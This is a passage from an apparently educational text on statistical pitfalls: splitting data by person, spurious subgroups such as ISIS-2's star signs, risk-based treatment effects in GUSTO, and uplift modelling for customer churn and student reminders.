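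In simulations with 100 records per person, splitting by record greatly underestimated the error on new people, while splitting by person estimated it closely. The gap narrowed as the number of people grew from 4 to 32, because recognising individuals became harder, but did not disappear. The Parkinson's dataset is only slightly larger, with 42 people and about 140 recordings each.

Saeb and colleagues also reviewed 62 studies that used wearable sensors or smartphones to predict clinical outcomes, 28 of which split their data by record. Among the 47 studies with usable figures, the median error was 5.6% for those that split by record and 13.0% for those that split by person. The studies covered different problems, so the split may not explain the whole difference. The experiments on a single dataset are better evidence, because only the split changed.

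The right split depends on what the model is for. Saeb and colleagues recommend training on earlier records and testing on later ones when the model will predict a known patient's future symptoms. That would suit a home-monitoring device. A random split does not test prediction of future symptoms either, because the model can learn from recordings made just before and after the one it must predict, and interpolation makes the scores of these recordings almost equal. A claim about subtypes concerns patients in general, so it needs a test on new patients.

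Max Little, one of the two creators of the Parkinson's dataset, responded to Saeb and colleagues in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies*. He argues that splitting by person leaves an important problem unsolved, because the split does not by itself stop a model from learning to recognise the people in its training data. The split can show that a model performs badly on new patients, but that model's α-curve would still reflect what it learned about the patients it was trained on.

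*Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation*, a later tutorial on health-care data, also warns about splitting data by record rather than by patient. In *CONTEXT-PCa*, a protocol for a study of prostate cancer detection from MRI scans, Huang, Yi and colleagues (2026) keep each man's scans in the same part of the data. Men under surveillance have repeated scans, and a random split would put near-duplicates on both sides.

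### What would support a subtype

The Parkinson's dataset contains no subtype labels, so the analysis could not test whether jitter matters more in one subtype than in another. It could still have tested whether there are stable groups by training 42 networks, leaving out a different patient each time, and computing the slopes for the patient left out. If some patients consistently have steep slopes on jitter while others do not, the cohort would at least not depend on a single fitted network.

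A stronger approach is to define the groups before seeing the results, so that researchers can't move a boundary until a difference appears. Huang and colleagues do this to test whether adding clinical information to an MRI model helps some men more than others. They fix the subgroups and cut-offs before analysing the test data. They use established clinical thresholds where these exist, and otherwise divide the patients into thirds, with boundaries set on a separate part of the data. The age groups are under 60, 60 to 69, and 70 or over.

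They also plan to estimate the difference between subgroups directly. Suppose extra information improves a model's accuracy by 3 percentage points in one group, with a margin of error of 2, and by 2 points in another, with a margin of 3. Only the first improvement is clearly above zero, but the two improvements differ by 1 point, with a margin of about 3.6, so there is no good evidence that the groups differ.

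Even so, Huang and colleagues treat all their subgroup analyses as exploratory, because they make many comparisons without adjusting for the number. Many of their margins of error are also probably somewhat too narrow. The protocol keeps each patient's scans together when splitting the data, but it computes these margins by resampling individual scans, and some men contribute several correlated scans.

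Researchers can also let an algorithm find the groups, if they check those groups on other data. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, search for groups of patients whose risk a model over- or underestimates. They split data on 30,510 heart attack patients, using 20% to fit six risk models, 60% to find groups and 20% to check them. The groups' estimated errors correlated strongly between the last two parts. In simulations where the model's risk estimates were correct for everyone, the method found a false group in about 5% of datasets, as intended.

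These groups show where a risk model makes mistakes and don't necessarily correspond to types of heart attack. Neher and Wolfson call their estimates exploratory too, because they used the same data to find the groups and to estimate the size of the errors in them. The separate test data reduce this problem.

Group size matters as well, and recent studies set different minimums:

- Neher and Wolfson recommend at least 50 patients per group.
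- Huang and colleagues require at least 30 scans with significant cancer and 30 without. They merge smaller groups with a neighbouring one or only describe them.
- Nabisubi, Kintu and colleagues (2026), in *Factors associated with prior pregnancy loss among multigravid women*, require at least 20 women in the smaller outcome group.

The last study covers 655 women in Uganda. Its group from northern tribes includes 20 women without a previous pregnancy loss and only 9 with one, so the results for that group are unreliable by this rule. Counting outcomes is more informative than counting patients, because if 7% of heart attack patients die, a group of 50 contains only three or four deaths. Even with 20 cases, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points if a model correctly identifies half of them. Nabisubi and colleagues describe their findings as hypothesis-generating.

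The Parkinson's data include only 42 patients, so no subtype could meet the minimum of 50. Counting recordings instead of patients would make the requirement meaningless, since 50 recordings could come from one person. If we used half the patients to find a subtype and the other half to check it, a subtype that makes up a fifth of patients would have about four people in each half.

Comparing SHAP values between the supposed subtypes would not settle the question. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* advises against using SHAP to compare individual patients across subgroups, because the attributions are not calibrated across patient populations. For example, suppose the predicted score rises by 2 points for each unit of jitter in every patient, and jitter is normally distributed with the same mean in two groups. If its standard deviation is 1 in the first group and 3 in the second,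 the mean absolute SHAP values are 1.6 and 4.8. Jitter would appear three times as important in the second group, although its effect per unit is the same in both.

Support from data the model did not use would be more convincing. In *Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease*, Tran, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on health records to find people who may have undiagnosed Alzheimer's. They then applied it to separate patients with genetic data. Patients the model classified as having Alzheimer's had higher average genetic risk scores than those it classified as not having it. This held for white, Hispanic and East Asian patients, but the paper does not report the same result for African American patients. The difference in average risk does not confirm anyone's diagnosis, but it is evidence that patients classified as having the disease differ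 from the others in more than the model's output.

Neurologists could assign Parkinson's subtypes from patients' movement symptoms without hearing the recordings. Researchers could then test whether the network's slopes on jitter differ between those subtypes in patients who were not in its training data.

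## Subgroups tested in randomised trials of heart attack treatment

Even a confirmed difference between Parkinson's subtypes would show only that a network's predictions are more sensitive to some patients' voices. Researchers need a randomised trial to find out whether a treatment works better for some patients than for others. Trials can also produce false subgroups. Two large trials of heart attack treatment provide examples of a false subgroup and a credible one.

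### Aspirin and star signs

The false subgroup comes from ISIS-2, the Second International Study of Infarct Survival. *Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither* (ISIS-2 Collaborative Group, 1988) reported on 17,187 patients who reached one of 417 hospitals within 24 hours of a suspected heart attack. The trial randomly assigned each patient to aspirin or a placebo for a month, and separately randomised who received streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots.

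In the first five weeks, 804 of the 8,587 patients assigned to aspirin died of vascular causes (9.4%), compared with 1,016 of the 8,600 assigned to placebo (11.8%). The paper reports this as a 23% reduction in the odds of death. The odds are the number of deaths divided by the number of survivors, so a risk of 10% means odds of 10/90.

As a warning to readers, the researchers also split the patients by star sign.

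| Patients | Change in the odds of vascular death with aspirin | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All | −23% | 4 points |
| Gemini or Libra | +9% | 13 points |
| The other ten signs | −28% | 5 points |

In one trial, aspirin seemed useless or slightly harmful for people born under Gemini or Libra, and very effective for everyone else. Nobody would treat patients based on their star sign. But aspirin also seemed not to reduce deaths among people with diabetes or people who had already had a heart attack, and these differences between groups were about as large. A doctor could easily think of a biological reason for either result.

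The ISIS-2 group believed neither subgroup result. Another trial had suggested the opposite about diabetes. Among patients with a previous heart attack, aspirin clearly prevented further heart attacks. Of the 1,454 patients on aspirin, 38 had another, compared with 66 of the 1,483 on placebo. The researchers described their subgroup results more as "evidence that such analyses are potentially misleading" than as evidence about who benefits.

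### What chance alone produces

A test at the 5% level gives a false positive in 5% of cases where there is no real difference. If an analyst runs 20 independent tests and none of the differences is real, the chance of at least one false positive is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64.$$

Splitting ISIS-2 by star sign leaves about 1,430 patients and 150 deaths per sign. If aspirin reduced the odds of death by 23% for every sign, the trial would still have about a 7% chance of showing more deaths with aspirin for any one sign. The chance of this happening for at least one of the twelve signs is 56%.

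An interaction test, which directly compares the effects in two groups, does not solve this problem. Based on the published figures, the effect for Gemini and Libra differs from the effect for the other signs by about 3.1 standard errors. The p-value is about 0.002, so chance alone would produce a difference this large in about two trials in a thousand. However, there are 66 possible pairs of signs, and picking the worst pair after the trial gives an average difference of 2.1 standard errors by chance alone. The result is therefore less impressive than it would be if somebody had named Gemini and Libra beforehand.

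The chance that the worst of the 66 pairs of star signs looks at least this bad is about 6%, and it is higher if the analyst could also have picked one sign or three. Accounting for these comparisons removes most of the apparent evidence, and the rest is too weak to outweigh the lack of any plausible way for a star sign to change the effect of aspirin.

Interaction tests also miss real differences, because they need much larger samples than a test of the overall effect. Suppose a trial estimates the overall effect with a standard error of $\sigma$. Each half of the patients gives an estimate with a standard error of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, and the difference between the two halves has a standard error of

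$$\sqrt{2\sigma^2 + 2\sigma^2} = 2\sigma.$$

A trial just large enough to detect an overall effect must be four times as large to detect a difference in effect of the same size between two halves of its patients. The difference has twice the standard error, and halving a standard error takes four times as many patients. *The PATH Statement Explanation and Elaboration Document* (Kent, van Klaveren and colleagues, 2020), a guide to analysing such differences, gives fourfold as the requirement under favourable conditions. If the difference is half as large as the overall effect, the trial must be 16 times as large. If the difference is as large as the overall effect but one group contains only 10% of the patients, the trial must be about 11 times as large.

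Even ISIS-2 was small by this standard. It would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in aspirin's effect between two halves of its patients only if aspirin had reduced the odds of death by about 11% in one half and 33% in the other.

A non-significant result in a subgroup is weak evidence that a treatment does not work there. The GISSI trial of streptokinase found a clear benefit overall but no significant benefit in patients over 65 or in those treated more than six hours after the pain began. The later ISIS-2 trial supported a benefit for these patients too, so doctors who withheld the drug from them would probably have been wrong.

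The ISIS-2 subgroup result on how soon patients entered the trial deserves more trust. Streptokinase reduced the odds of death by 35% in patients who entered within four hours of the start of pain, by 16% in those who entered after 5 to 12 hours, and by 21% after 13 to 24 hours. This comparison was named in the protocol as the most important subsidiary analysis, and animal experiments had given a reason to expect more benefit from early treatment. When the researchers combined six trials, the reduction was 31% in the first three hours and 14% after six.

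### One relative effect, different absolute benefits

A treatment can save many more lives in one group than in another even when its relative effect is the same in both. Suppose it reduces every patient's risk of death by 25%. The last column of the table adds a side effect that kills 2 in every 100 patients, whatever their initial risk.

| Risk without treatment | Risk after a 25% reduction | Lives saved per 100 patients | Net lives saved after the side effect |
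|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3% | 1 | −1 |
| 40% | 30% | 10 | 8 |

The relative reduction is the same in both rows, but the absolute benefit is ten times as large in the second. When the side effect is counted, the treatment leaves low-risk patients worse off and high-risk patients better off, so a patient deciding about treatment needs the absolute figures.

Whether an effect counts as constant depends on the scale used to measure it, as with the ethnicity gaps in the COMPAS scores. The two common relative scales, the odds ratio and the risk ratio, can give different answers. At a risk of 4%, a 25% reduction in either the odds or the risk saves about 1 patient in 100. At a risk of 40%, a 25% reduction in the odds saves 6.7 patients in 100, while the same reduction in risk saves 10.

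### Who gains from the more expensive drug

The credible subgroup comes from GUSTO, a trial that compared streptokinase with a newer clot-dissolving drug, tissue plasminogen activator (tPA). *RCT Analyses With Covariate Adjustment* (2020) reports that 653 of 10,348 patients assigned to tPA (6.3%) died within 30 days, compared with 1,475 of 20,162 assigned to streptokinase (7.3%). tPA saved one more life per 100 patients, but it also caused more bleeding in the brain and cost roughly $2,000 more per dose, according to *Use of the less expensive streptokinase over tPA is difficult to justify*, a summary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality.

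Kent, Hayward and colleagues (2002), in *An independently derived and validated predictive model for selecting patients*, used a model developed independently of the trial to predict how much each of 24,146 GUSTO patients would benefit from tPA. The model predicted that a quarter of the patients would receive 61% of the reduction in deaths, and that half would receive 85%. The last column below applies these shares to the trial's average gain of one life per 100 patients.

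| Patients, ordered by predicted benefit | Share of the total benefit | Lives saved per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | 61% | 2.4 |
| Second quarter | 24% | 1.0 |
| Bottom half | 15% | 0.3 |

AHRQ estimates the gain in the top quarter at about 2 per 100. At $2,000 per patient, the table implies a cost of about $80,000 per death avoided in the top quarter and about $670,000 in the bottom half. Patients who stood to gain most tended to be older, have lower blood pressure, have damage to the front wall of the heart, and receive treatment sooner.

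These shares are predictions, but they agreed well with the observed outcomes when Kent and colleagues divided the patients into quarters by risk. For some patients, tPA's extra risk of bleeding in the brain exceeded its expected benefit. With that risk included, the model predicted that giving tPA to half the patients and streptokinase to the rest would work about as well as giving everyone tPA.

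Steyerberg, Kent and van Klaveren (2021), in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB) 2020*, found a similar pattern in a separate analysis of 30,510 patients, whose risk of death they predicted from six characteristics. The benefit of tPA rose from 0.2 lives saved per 100 patients in the lowest quarter of risk to 2.4 in the highest. There was no good evidence that the drug's relative effect was larger for any kind of patient (p = 0.30).

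A constant relative effect is enough to explain the pattern. Across the whole trial, the odds of death with tPA were 0.85 times the odds with streptokinase. If that ratio applied to everyone, tPA would save 0.15 more lives than streptokinase per 100 patients with a 1% risk of death, and 2.4 more per 100 patients with a 19% risk.

The estimate from the top quarter alone is imprecise. If 19% of its patients died on streptokinase, the benefit of 2.4 percentage points has a margin of error of about 1.8 points. The result is credible mainly because the whole trial established that tPA reduces deaths, and because patients at higher risk have more risk to reduce. The analysts also compared only levels of risk, and could predict which group should gain more. In the star-sign analysis, both the choice of groups and the direction of the difference came from the results.

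The same reasoning applies to subgroups defined by one feature. In GUSTO, patients with damage to the front wall of the heart had a larger absolute benefit from tPA. NICE, which issues treatment guidance for the health service in England, noted that this may simply reflect their higher initial risk. The difference can help doctors choose a drug even if the location of the damage doesn't affect how the drug works.

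### Predicted risk and observed outcome

Each quarter of predicted risk is an output band of a prediction model. Selecting patients by output makes their features dependent within the band, as it did for the casual cyclists, but it does not bias the comparison between treatments. Age, blood pressure and the other features in the risk model describe patients before treatment, so the treatment cannot affect which quarter a patient is in. Each quarter is in effect a smaller randomised trial, because patients within it are still assigned to drugs at random and the two treatment groups otherwise differ only by chance.

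Splitting patients by their observed outcome invalidates this comparison. An analyst who looks only at patients who died, for example, will find 100% mortality with both treatments. Splitting by an earlier outcome, such as the amount of heart damage a week after treatment, is less obviously wrong but can make a helpful treatment look harmful.

Suppose each arm of a trial has 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 200 of them end up with severe heart damage. The 100 worst cases have a 50% risk of death and the other 100 have a 30% risk. Treatment has no effect on the worst cases, but it reduces the damage in the other 100 to mild and halves their risk to 15%. The remaining 800 patients have mild damage and a 5% risk with or without treatment.

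| | Without treatment | With treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with severe damage | 200 | 100 |
| Deaths among them | 80 (40%) | 50 (50%) |
| Patients with mild damage | 800 | 900 |
| Deaths among them | 40 (5%) | 55 (6.1%) |
| All deaths | 120 (12%) | 105 (10.5%) |

Treatment saves 15 lives and raises nobody's risk, yet mortality is higher with treatment in both the severe and mild groups. This happens because treatment moves the 100 healthiest patients in the severe group to the mild group, where they are the sickest. If we had split the patients by damage predicted before treatment, treatment would not have changed which group anyone was in.

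Fitting the risk model only to untreated patients, who show what happens without treatment, can also exaggerate the benefit for high-risk patients, because the model partly fits chance outcomes. Suppose that, by chance, many left-handed patients in the untreated arm died. The model would then rate left-handed patients as high-risk. Their deaths would raise the death rate in the highest-risk quarter of the untreated arm, while left-handed patients in the treated arm would die at the normal rate. Treatment would therefore seem to help high-risk patients more than it does. To avoid this, the PATH explanation document recommends a model from outside the trial or, failing that, one fitted to both arms without using the treatment as a feature.

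### Modelling risk and modelling effects

This advice is one of the recommendations that a panel of 16 experts made in *The Predictive Approaches to Treatment effect Heterogeneity (PATH) Statement* (Kent, Paulus and colleagues, 2020). The panel objected to the usual practice of splitting a trial by one feature at a time, because each patient belongs to many such subgroups. A 75-year-old woman with diabetes could find three different estimates of her benefit in the same paper. The panel recommended combining several features into one prediction instead, and distinguished two ways of doing so.

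**Risk modelling** predicts the outcome without considering the treatment. With $x_j$ for the features before treatment, a typical model is

$$\log\frac{P(Y=1)}{1 - P(Y=1)} = b_0 + \sum_j b_j x_j.$$

The analyst divides patients by predicted risk, often into quarters, and compares the treatments within each group on the absolute and relative scales. Both GUSTO analyses divided patients this way.

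**Effect modelling** includes the treatment $T$, which is 1 or 0, and lets its effect depend on the features:

$$\log\frac{P(Y=1)}{1 - P(Y=1)} = b_0 + \sum_j b_j x_j + cT + \sum_j d_j x_j T.$$

Treatment changes a patient's log-odds by $c + \sum_j d_j x_j$. With ten features, there are ten interaction coefficients $d_j$ to estimate, each with the low power described above. Some effect models use machine learning instead of a fixed equation, which allows even more kinds of interaction.

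The PATH panel recommends risk modelling mainly for trials with a clear overall effect, especially if patients' risks vary widely and the treatment has serious harms or burdens. It recommends effect modelling only for interactions that are already highly credible, which it expects to be rare in trials of ordinary size.

Risk modelling can miss differences between patients who have the same risk for different reasons. In trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the benefit depended strongly on C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation that was not in the risk model. The effect model, which included it, predicted the benefit better in two further trials.

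Quarters are also a crude way to predict an individual's benefit, because risk can still vary widely within a quarter. In *Estimating individualized treatment effects from randomized controlled trials*, Rekkas, Rijnbeek and colleagues (2023) compared alternatives in simulated trials of 4,250 patients. When the relative effect was constant, a model with a constant effect had a typical error of 0.9 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a model that let the effect change steadily with risk. When the relative effect did change steadily and strongly with risk, the constant-effect model's error rose to 2.7 points, while the more flexible model's was 1.5. The flexible model was therefore considerably more accurate when the effect changed with risk, and only slightly less accurate when it didn't.

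PATH advises caution when a trial finds no overall effect. Its explanation document cites 18 such trials in which risk modelling produced nothing clinically informative. Huber, Beilstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Variable-at-a-Time Subgroup Analyses*, present a possible exception, a trial of tPA (alteplase) for stroke. Among 3,010 patients, the share who were alive and independent after six months differed by 1.5 percentage points between the arms (margin of error 3.4). But the effect varied with the predicted chance of recovery (p = 0.0003). The drug may have helped the half of patients with the poorest outlook and harmed the quarter with the best outlook.

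There was some reason to expect this, because the drug dissolves clots but can also cause bleeding, and patients who would recover anyway have little to gain from it. But the risk model came from the same trial, so the pattern still needs to be confirmed in other patients.

### How often subgroup claims are credible

ICEMAN, the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses, is a tool for judging claims that a treatment works differently in different patients. This section applies its five criteria for randomised trials to the two heart attack trials.

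| Criterion | Aspirin and star signs | tPA and predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Did the analysts test only a few interactions? | No, twelve signs and many other subgroups | Yes, one risk score |
| Did earlier evidence support the difference? | No | Yes, for absolute benefit |
| Did they predict its direction? | No | Yes |
| Did they avoid arbitrary cut-offs chosen from the data? | No, they grouped the signs afterwards | Yes, they used quarters |
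| Does an interaction test make chance unlikely? | Apparently (p ≈ 0.002), but they chose the groups afterwards | No (p = 0.30), but the claim does not need a changing relative effect |

The false star-sign effect has a much smaller p-value than the risk-group effect, so someone who relied on the interaction test alone would accept the first and dismiss the second.

*Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs* (Selby, Maas and colleagues, 2025) used four of these criteria to assess 65 reports that cited PATH and together reanalysed 162 trials. It left out the criterion about direction, which is hard to apply to a model with many features. Seven reports used both approaches, so there were 72 analyses.

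| | Risk modelling | Effect modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses | 31 | 41 |
| Claimed that the treatment effect varied | 23 | 31 |
| Claims judged credible | 20 (87%) | 10 (32%) |

Of the 65 reports, 24 (37%) contained a credible difference large enough to affect treatment decisions. In one trial of a drug to prevent blood clots in cancer patients, the 67% of patients at lowest risk did not benefit and bled more. Higher risk did not always mean more benefit. Vitamin A injections for extremely premature babies helped the half at lower risk of lung disease, with no sign of benefit in the quarter at highest risk. In such cases the relative effect also varies with risk, so multiplying each patient's risk by the average relative effect would give the wrong estimate of their benefit.

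Most of the effect models tested many features in fairly small samples. The median analysis had 2,294 patients and 17 features that might change the effect. With 17 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive would be 58%. Eleven of twelve effect-modelling analyses of trials with no overall effect reported finding patients who responded differently. Selby and colleagues judged three of these claims credible.

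Two teams applied the same type of machine-learning model to the same pair of blood pressure trials, and only one found that the effect varied. In another report, the evidence changed with the random seed, the arbitrary number that starts the algorithm. Nine of the ten credible effect models had passed a test on patients whose data were not used to build them, usually patients in another trial.

The gap between 87% and 32% partly reflects the criteria. A risk model tests one score, has prior support and uses preset groups, so it does well on them almost automatically. Two of the reviewers had also helped produce PATH, and analyses that find nothing are less likely to be published. The 37% therefore probably overestimates how often such an analysis would find something useful in a newly completed trial.

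## Customers likely to leave and customers who respond to an offer

Companies that want to keep their customers also have to choose between modelling the risk that a customer will leave and modelling the effect of an offer, and most model the risk. They train a model on past customers to predict who will leave (churn), rank current customers by predicted risk, and send those at the top a discount or a gift. Feature importance often shapes the campaign too. If complaints and falling usage are the model's most important features, marketers design the offer for an unhappy customer who uses the service less and less.

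But the company needs to know whose decision the offer would change. Suppose it can afford 100 offers and has two segments of 100 customers each.

| Segment | Leave without the offer | Leave with the offer | Customers saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 60 | 59 | 1 |
| Low risk | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Targeting customers by their response to the offer, rather than by their risk of leaving, saves ten customers instead of one. A model trained on customers who never received the offer cannot show this difference, however accurately it predicts who leaves.

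### Gifts for members and credit for phone users

In *Retention Futility*, Ascarza (2018) tested the usual practice of targeting the customers most likely to leave, using two field experiments. A membership organisation in North America added a gift to the renewal notices of a random group of members. A wireless company in the Middle East texted a random group of customers an offer of extra credit if they topped up their phones. Ascarza then used random forests to estimate from past behaviour and other customer data how strongly each customer would respond. According to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O’Dell Award for Retention Futility*, targeting customers by response instead of risk lowered churn by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. In some cases, targeting the customers at highest risk increased churn.

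Grewal (2019) explains in *Ascarza's "Retention Futility"* that the comparison between the two policies is a simulation based on the experimental data. Neither company ran the policies against each other. Random assignment makes the simulation possible. Suppose a targeting rule would select 1,000 of the customers in an experiment, and 500 of them received the offer. If 150 of those 500 left, compared with 200 of the other 500, the offer reduces churn among the selected customers from 40% to 30%. An analyst can evaluate any number of rules this way on the same experiment, provided they don't judge a rule on the same outcomes they used to build it.

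Customers also differ in value. If an offer costs $10 and lowers a customer's chance of leaving by 5 percentage points, it loses $5 on average when the customer is worth $100 and earns $40 when the customer is worth $1,000. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* therefore ranks customers by the expected change in profit from the offer. It reports that in two field experiments this approach led to significantly more profitable campaigns than those based on competing models.

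### Good advice that made customers leave

*The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* (Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher, 2016) studies a campaign that backfired. The 64,147 customers in the study belonged to a wireless company in South America, bought a fixed amount of credit each month and regularly topped it up. Based on their past usage, all of them would have saved money on a larger plan. The company phoned 54,089 of them, chosen at random, to recommend its two largest plans, and offered $15 of extra credit a month for three months to anyone who upgraded. It did not contact the other 10,058.

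Over the next three months, 10.0% of the customers in the first group left, compared with 6.4% in the second. The campaign therefore caused about 1,900 customers to leave. It had no measurable effect on how much the remaining customers spent.

Only 828 people accepted the offer, and 5.9% of them left, compared with 6.4% of the control group. But people who are about to leave have little reason to accept a new plan, so those who accepted were probably less likely to leave anyway, and the lower rate isn't good evidence that the campaign worked. Like splitting heart attack patients by the damage a week after treatment, this comparison loses the benefit of random assignment.

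Ascarza and colleagues suggest that the call drew attention to past overspending and made customers realise how easy it is to switch. Customers who declined the offer but changed plan anyway made up 8.1% of the whole treatment group, while only 6.5% of the control group changed plan at all, which supports the idea that the call made switching seem easier. The researchers could not see whether the customers who left had joined a competitor.

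They doubt that mere contact drove people away, because another of the company's campaigns, a text message offering a cheaper handset, did not significantly increase churn. This evidence is weak because 0.54% of the customers who declined that offer left, compared with 0.41% of the control group. The difference of 0.13 percentage points has a margin of error of about 0.14, so the message may have increased churn by a third or more.

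### Features that predict leaving and features that predict response

The plan experiment also shows that these can be different features. The table splits customers by their behaviour before the campaign.

| Customers | Left without a call | Left with a call | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling spending | 6.3% | 10.9% | 4.6 |
| Rising spending | 6.6% | 9.0% | 2.4 |
| Variable spending | 6.7% | 11.5% | 4.8 |
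| Steady spending | 6.1% | 8.8% | 2.7 |

Without a call, customers with falling spending were no more likely to leave than those with rising spending. But the call increased the chance of leaving almost twice as much for customers with falling spending, a difference of 2.2 points with a margin of error of about 1.1.

The paper's regression table makes this result look weaker than it is, apparently because two rows are in the wrong order. The table lists −0.084 for the interaction between the call and the spending trend, and −0.257 for the interaction between the call and the customer's plan. In a simpler model without interactions, the trend coefficient should roughly equal its control-group value plus 84% of the interaction, since 84% of customers were in the treatment group. An interaction of −0.257 gives −0.28, close to the published −0.290, while −0.084 gives only −0.13. The plan coefficients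 also agree only if we swap the two rows.

Ascarza and colleagues conclude that the call most harmed customers who were already likely to leave, and count falling spending as a sign of high risk. But the model behind this claim was trained on data that included the treatment group, so its risk estimates partly reflect how people reacted to the call. Any company that trains a churn model on customers it has already contacted can make the same mistake.

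The researchers also compared four smaller segments of customers who were in the top or bottom fifth for both variability and spending beyond the plan's credit. The call increased churn by more than 7 points in both segments with variable spending. Churn fell by 0.7 points in the segment with steady spending and little excess, but the standard error was 1.6 points. The experiment therefore gives good reason not to call customers with variable spending, but does not establish that calling anyone reduces churn.

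The segment where churn fell also had the highest churn without a call, at 8.8%. This could easily be a coincidence, although it seems to support targeting by risk. Each segment's control group had only about 400 customers. If unusually many of them leave by chance, the segment looks riskier and the call looks more helpful, because both figures depend on the control group's churn.

### How a causal forest estimates response

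An uplift model predicts how much an offer changes each customer's outcome. Let $Y$ be 1 for customers who leave and $T$ be 1 for those who receive the offer. For customers with features $x$, the model estimates

$$\tau(x) = P(Y = 1 \mid T = 1, x) - P(Y = 1 \mid T = 0, x).$$

A negative value means that the offer keeps customers. If the company assigned the offer at random, this difference is a treatment effect.

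The simplest approach is to train one model on customers who received the offer and another on those who did not, then subtract their predictions. Small errors in the two models can add up to a large error in the difference. If the true chances of leaving are 15% with the offer and 20% without it, and the models predict 14% and 21%, the estimated effect is −7 percentage points instead of −5.

A causal forest looks for differences in the effect directly. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, used one with 3,000 trees. In a typical version, the procedure is as follows:

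1. Draw a random sample of customers and divide it into two halves.
2. In the first half, find the split that makes the estimated effects in the two resulting groups differ most. Split those groups in the same way until they reach a minimum size.
3. Sort the second half into the same groups, and use only these customers to estimate the effects.
4. Repeat the first three steps for every tree.
5. For a new customer, give each customer in the data a weight $w_i(x)$ according to how often the two fall into the same group. Compare the weighted averages with and without the offer:

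$$\hat\tau(x) = \frac{\sum_{T_i = 1} w_i(x)\,Y_i}{\sum_{T_i = 1} w_i(x)} - \frac{\sum_{T_i = 0} w_i(x)\,Y_i}{\sum_{T_i = 0} w_i(x)}.$$

Using one half of the data to choose the groups and the other half to estimate their effects is called honesty. Suppose an offer has no effect on anyone, and an analyst uses the first half to estimate its effect in ten separate groups, each with a standard error of 3 points. The largest of the ten estimates will be about 4.6 points on average. If the analyst picks the group with that estimate and estimates its effect again on the second half, the average result is 0, because the new estimate doesn't depend on the chance differences that made the group stand out.

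Each tree's estimates are less precise because they use only half of its sample. A forest recovers some of the lost precision because each tree divides the customers differently, so a customer's data can help choose the groups in one tree and estimate the effects in another.

Honest estimates can still be noisy. Athey and colleagues checked theirs with ten-fold cross-validation and found that the differences between groups were real but smaller than the forest predicted. When two groups' predicted effects differed by 10 points, their actual effects differed by about 5.5 to 8 points.

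### When higher risk means a weaker response

Fernández-Loría, Hou and Loría (2022), in *When Do Experiments Improve Treatment Prioritization?*, which they revised in December 2026, explain how risk and response are related. In their model, a customer stays if an underlying score plus a random component exceeds a threshold. With $F$ for the logistic function, the chance of staying is

$$F(\mu(x)) \text{ without the offer} \qquad\text{and}\qquad F(\mu(x) + \delta(x)) \text{ with it.}$$

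A feature can affect the starting score $\mu$, the push from the offer $\delta$, or both. Poor reception at home might make a customer likely to leave without making a discount any more persuasive. Past data without offers contain information only about $\mu$, so a feature can be very important in a churn model trained on those data and still not affect $\delta$.

Even if the push is the same for everyone, its effect in percentage points depends on risk, as in the COMPAS example. The table uses a push of 0.5, which reduces everyone's odds of leaving by 39%.

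| Chance of leaving without the offer | With the offer | Customers saved per 100 offers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.1% | 1.9 |
| 20% | 13.2% | 6.8 |
| 56% | 43.6% | 12.4 |
| 80% | 70.8% | 9.2 |
| 95% | 92.0% | 3.0 |

The benefit increases with risk, as it did for the heart attack patients in GUSTO, until risk reaches about 56%. Beyond that point, the benefit decreases. This may explain part of Ascarza's result, since Fernández-Loría and colleagues note that the highest-risk customers in her campaigns almost always left and did not respond to the offer.

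It cannot explain the two invented segments at the start. The offer reduces the odds of leaving by 56% in the low-risk segment. The same reduction in the high-risk segment would lower churn from 60% to 40% and save 20 customers, so targeting by risk would be better. Targeting by risk fails in that example only because the high-risk customers respond much more weakly to the offer. Similarly, the groups in the plan experiment had almost the same risk without a call but reacted to it very differently.

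A company can therefore use an experiment to learn where the effect peaks along the risk scale and how customers with the same risk differ in their response. The first takes far less data, because with a constant push there is only one number to estimate. If the push is modest, the company can approximate it without an experiment by ranking customers by how close their risk is to 50%. Some marketers already follow a similar rule and advertise to "movable middles", people whose chance of buying a brand is between about 20% and 80%.

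### Reminders for students who were already likely to act

Athey and colleagues compared such rankings in an experiment at the City University of New York. In 2017, a random half of 25,167 community college students received texts and emails reminding them to renew their applications for federal financial aid. On-time renewals rose from 37% to 43%. The researchers then estimated how much of this gain would remain if only half the students could get reminders.

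| Students who get reminders | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| Those least likely to renew without one | Under a third |
| A random half | 50% |
| Those with the largest effects in the causal forest | 68% (60–77%) |
| Those with the largest effects in a model with a constant push | 75% (67–84%) |

Reminding the students who seemed to need it most was worse than choosing at random. They were probably too far from renewing for a text message to change their decision. Choosing the students most likely to renew worked much better, and even beat the causal forest when a large share of students got reminders.

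The model in the last row predicts each student's chance of renewing without a reminder, then adds the same amount to every student's log-odds to represent the reminder's effect. It ignores any other differences in response, yet it did at least as well as the forest. Its range overlaps the forest's, so its lead over the forest is less certain than its lead over the first two rankings.

A simple model that predicts risk can rank people by treatment effect better than a model that estimates the effects themselves, because effects are harder to estimate than risks. Fernández-Loría and colleagues give an example with two people whose chances of acting without treatment are 20% and 10%. Treatment adds 0.5 to each person's log-odds of acting, which raises their chances by 9.2 and 5.5 percentage points. If every estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 3 points, ranking the two by estimated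 effect puts them in the wrong order 19% of the time. Ranking them by estimated chance of acting without treatment gets the order wrong only 1% of the time, because those chances differ by 10 points while the effects differ by 3.7.

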